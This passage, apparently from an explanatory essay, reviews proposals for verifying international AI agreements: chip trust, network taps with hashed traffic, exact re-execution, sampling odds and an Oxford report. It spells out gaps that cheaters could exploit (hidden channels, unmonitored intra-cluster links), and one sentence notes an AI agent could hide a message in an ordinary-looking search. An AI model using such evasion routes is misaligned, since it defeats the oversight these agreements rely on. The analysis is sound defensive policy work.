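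Cankaya argues that rival states should not depend on any chip that both would have to trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its transistors, without adding or moving any part of the circuit. Such a change is almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Modern AI chips are among the most complex products ever made, and inspecting one fully would destroy it.

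A treaty also makes the inspected state the potential attacker. That state controls the building, may have influence over the chip makers, and can practise attacks on identical machines for as long as it likes. Attacks using interposers that cost less than $1,000 have already broken the enclaves on sale today.

Gloria Z accepts much of this, and regards the chip makers' control of the attestation keys as the biggest unsolved problem. Gloria Z hopes open chip designs will gradually make the hardware auditable, whereas Cankaya wants researchers to give such efforts very low priority. For a regulator whose country already relies on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, commercial enclaves are a reasonable starting point. Between rival states, Cankaya has the better argument for now, because nobody can tell from an open design whether the factory followed it.

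### Cankaya's alternative

In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own computers. Simple optical parts, which both sides can inspect, control what passes between them. A fibre splitter, for example, copies a light signal using strands of glass fused together, so an inspector with a microscope can see whether someone has tampered with it. The system would work roughly like this:

1. Guards, cameras and sensors surround a group of servers, so that data can enter or leave only through known cables.
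2. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic and calculates a hash for every small group of packets. Nobody can reprogram the tap, and it does not interpret the traffic.
3. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator receives the same stream through a splitter and recalculates the hashes, to confirm that the tap is not leaking anything else.
4. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists the job that each range of hashes belongs to.
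5. The inspectors later pick hashes at random and challenge the operator to produce the data behind them.
6. The operator sends the data to an isolated room in its own building. Computers belonging to the operator, the inspectors and a third party compare the data with the hashes and run the job again.
7. Software in the room checks whether the job followed the rules. If all the computers agree, the room releases a short verdict to both sides.

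The hashes act as commitments, so once the inspectors have them, the operator can no longer replace the traffic with an innocent version. Inspectors can also recheck old records with better software, so an operator who cheats has to fool future methods as well as present ones.

A malicious tap could leak secrets while sending the correct hashes, by varying their timing or the colour of the light. To prevent this, the operator converts the light into an electrical signal and back before the hashes leave the building, and sends them in batches or at random intervals. The inspectors' device receives a copy of what the operator sends, so the inspectors can tell whether the operator altered any hashes.

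### Running the same job twice

Re-execution works only if an honest job gives the same result the second time. This is hard because computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c), and GPUs add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests in a batch. A tiny difference can change a token and every token after it.

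Cankaya's solution is to record everything that affects the order of the additions, including the type of GPU, the software version and the way engineers split the model between GPUs. Only the batch size keeps changing during inference, so the operator must log it at every step. Other computers can then reproduce the original arithmetic exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small model, with software not yet optimised for speed.

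The isolated room also needs fast GPUs, which the inspectors do not trust. A small, trusted computer sends these GPUs the job's inputs but not the answer the operator declared. Without that answer, a sabotaged GPU can reliably match it only by doing the calculation.

### The physical perimeter

The taps are useless if data can bypass them. Guards would have to watch who enters the building and which devices they touch, and inspectors would examine random samples of the equipment. Sensors would monitor for radio and sound signals, while filters on the power lines and deliberate radio noise would make hidden communication harder. Around the AI servers, Cankaya aims only to limit any hidden channel to less than a few kilobits a second, which would already make it hard to use the servers secretly for much. The isolated room needs far stricter protection, because the inspectors' own computers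 handle the operator's secrets there.

Cankaya relies on deterrence to make this affordable. A state that wants to cheat in secret fails if inspectors catch it even once, so the system does not have to stop every attempt. But a software bug or a faulty memory chip could also cause a failed check, and a cheat could use this as an excuse. If inspectors treated every error as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. The two sides would need a procedure for finding the cause of a failed check, which Cankaya leaves for later work.

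### How much can a small sample catch?

If inspectors check a randomly chosen share s of all jobs, and k of the jobs break the rules, the probability that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k

Suppose they check 0.1% of jobs and the operator commits 5,000 violations:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^5,000 ≈ 0.993

The probability of detecting at least one violation is about 99.3%. It falls to 39% with 500 violations and to less than 10% with 100.

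Cankaya uses the same formula with the roles reversed. If a share p of all jobs break the rules and inspectors make n checks, they catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance, they need about 300 checks if 1% of jobs break the rules and 3,000 if 0.1% do. These numbers barely depend on the size of the data centre, so inspectors can rule out large-scale cheating with relatively few checks.

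Rare violations take many more checks to detect. In Cankaya's fleet with 17 billion requests a day, inspectors could detect violations with 3,000 checks if 0.1% of requests, or 17 million, were violations. If only 5,000 were, inspectors would need to check 17 million requests for a 99.3% chance of catching at least one. Re-execution might still be practical at that rate, since it would use the equivalent of about 200 of the 200,000 GPUs if it ran as fast as the original work. But if an agreement forbids even one dangerous conversation, inspectors cannot rely on sampling to find it.

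The formula also makes several assumptions:

- Every check recognises a violation. If checks miss half of them, the 99.3% in the first example falls to 92%.
- The operator cannot predict the sample or change its records after learning which jobs the inspectors chose.
- The operator answers every challenge, or faces the same consequences as for a violation.
- Hidden jobs enter the sample. If they leave no trace in the recorded traffic, the probability of catching them is zero, however many other jobs the inspectors check.

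The final assumption is the most doubtful. For inference, Cankaya would tap the traffic entering and leaving each group of a few hundred accelerators, but not the traffic between chips in the same group. The 100 GPUs in Gloria Z's example would fit inside one group, so they could exchange training results without adding anything to the record. The tap would still record data and programs entering and the finished model leaving, unless the operator disguised them or used a hidden channel. To monitor training properly, inspectors would have to draw the perimeter around the whole cluster or tap the much faster links inside it. Otherwise they would depend on memory challenges and resource accounting to detect that the chips were doing something else.

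### What exists and what is still a proposal

Cankaya's complete system is still a design on paper, though engineers have built or tested versions of many of its parts.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Stock exchanges and telephone companies use taps to record traffic | A commercial tap that hashes traffic at full speed; Cankaya knows of none |
| Removal of hidden signals from packets | A research prototype on a programmable switch | A version with fixed circuits that an attacker cannot reprogram |
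| Exact re-execution | Software that reproduces the arithmetic of Qwen3 4B | Enough speed for large models |
| Memory wiping | Early experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design | A tested method that works against a hostile operator |
| Isolated room | Simple devices that check nuclear warheads without revealing their design | A version powerful enough to rerun AI jobs |
| AI inspectors | A demonstration that used power, memory and temperature data to tell training from inference | Resistance to text written to mislead the inspector |

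Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Whether that is achievable depends partly on what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, which Cankaya lists as an open question.

### The Oxford report's assessment

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Rules on AI in weapons would remain hard to verify even then. Agreements to pool resources for a shared project are already verifiable, because a joint institution gives its members most of the information they need.

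These conclusions rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training across many small data centres and that militaries will use AI for secret work. But the five-year estimate is an expert judgement about technology that does not yet fully exist, and it depends on governments making a major effort.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. One uses the confidential computing features in existing chips, and the other uses taps and sealed enclosures like Cankaya's. They suggest running both at once, so that a cheat would have to defeat two independent systems. They expect that hardware outside the AI chips could take as little as several months to design, build and deploy, while new features inside the chips would take years. However, they acknowledge many open questions about the cost and difficulty of installing taps at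 scale, so several months seems optimistic for a whole country's data centres.

They would rerun the jobs in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. Cankaya prefers a room in the operator's building, so that secret data never leave, even in encrypted form. A neutral site needs fewer guarded rooms but would be a very attractive target. Harack and colleagues note that no civilian AI data centre is thought able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state.

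Their scheme also has trouble with AI that uses outside tools such as the internet, because these can carry information in and out in ways that inspectors may never be able to verify. This is a serious limitation now that many AI agents work online. Taps would record the web pages an agent received, so inspectors could rerun the job with the same pages, but an agent could still hide a message in an ordinary-looking search.

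None of these methods can reveal an undeclared data centre. Harack and colleagues rely on satellite images, intelligence work and records of investment in chips and power supplies to find one. Ruiloba Portilla points out that satellites can miss underwater or well-disguised sites. Tracking chips from the factory until their destruction would make it harder to assemble a secret cluster, but it would be difficult to include chips already sold.
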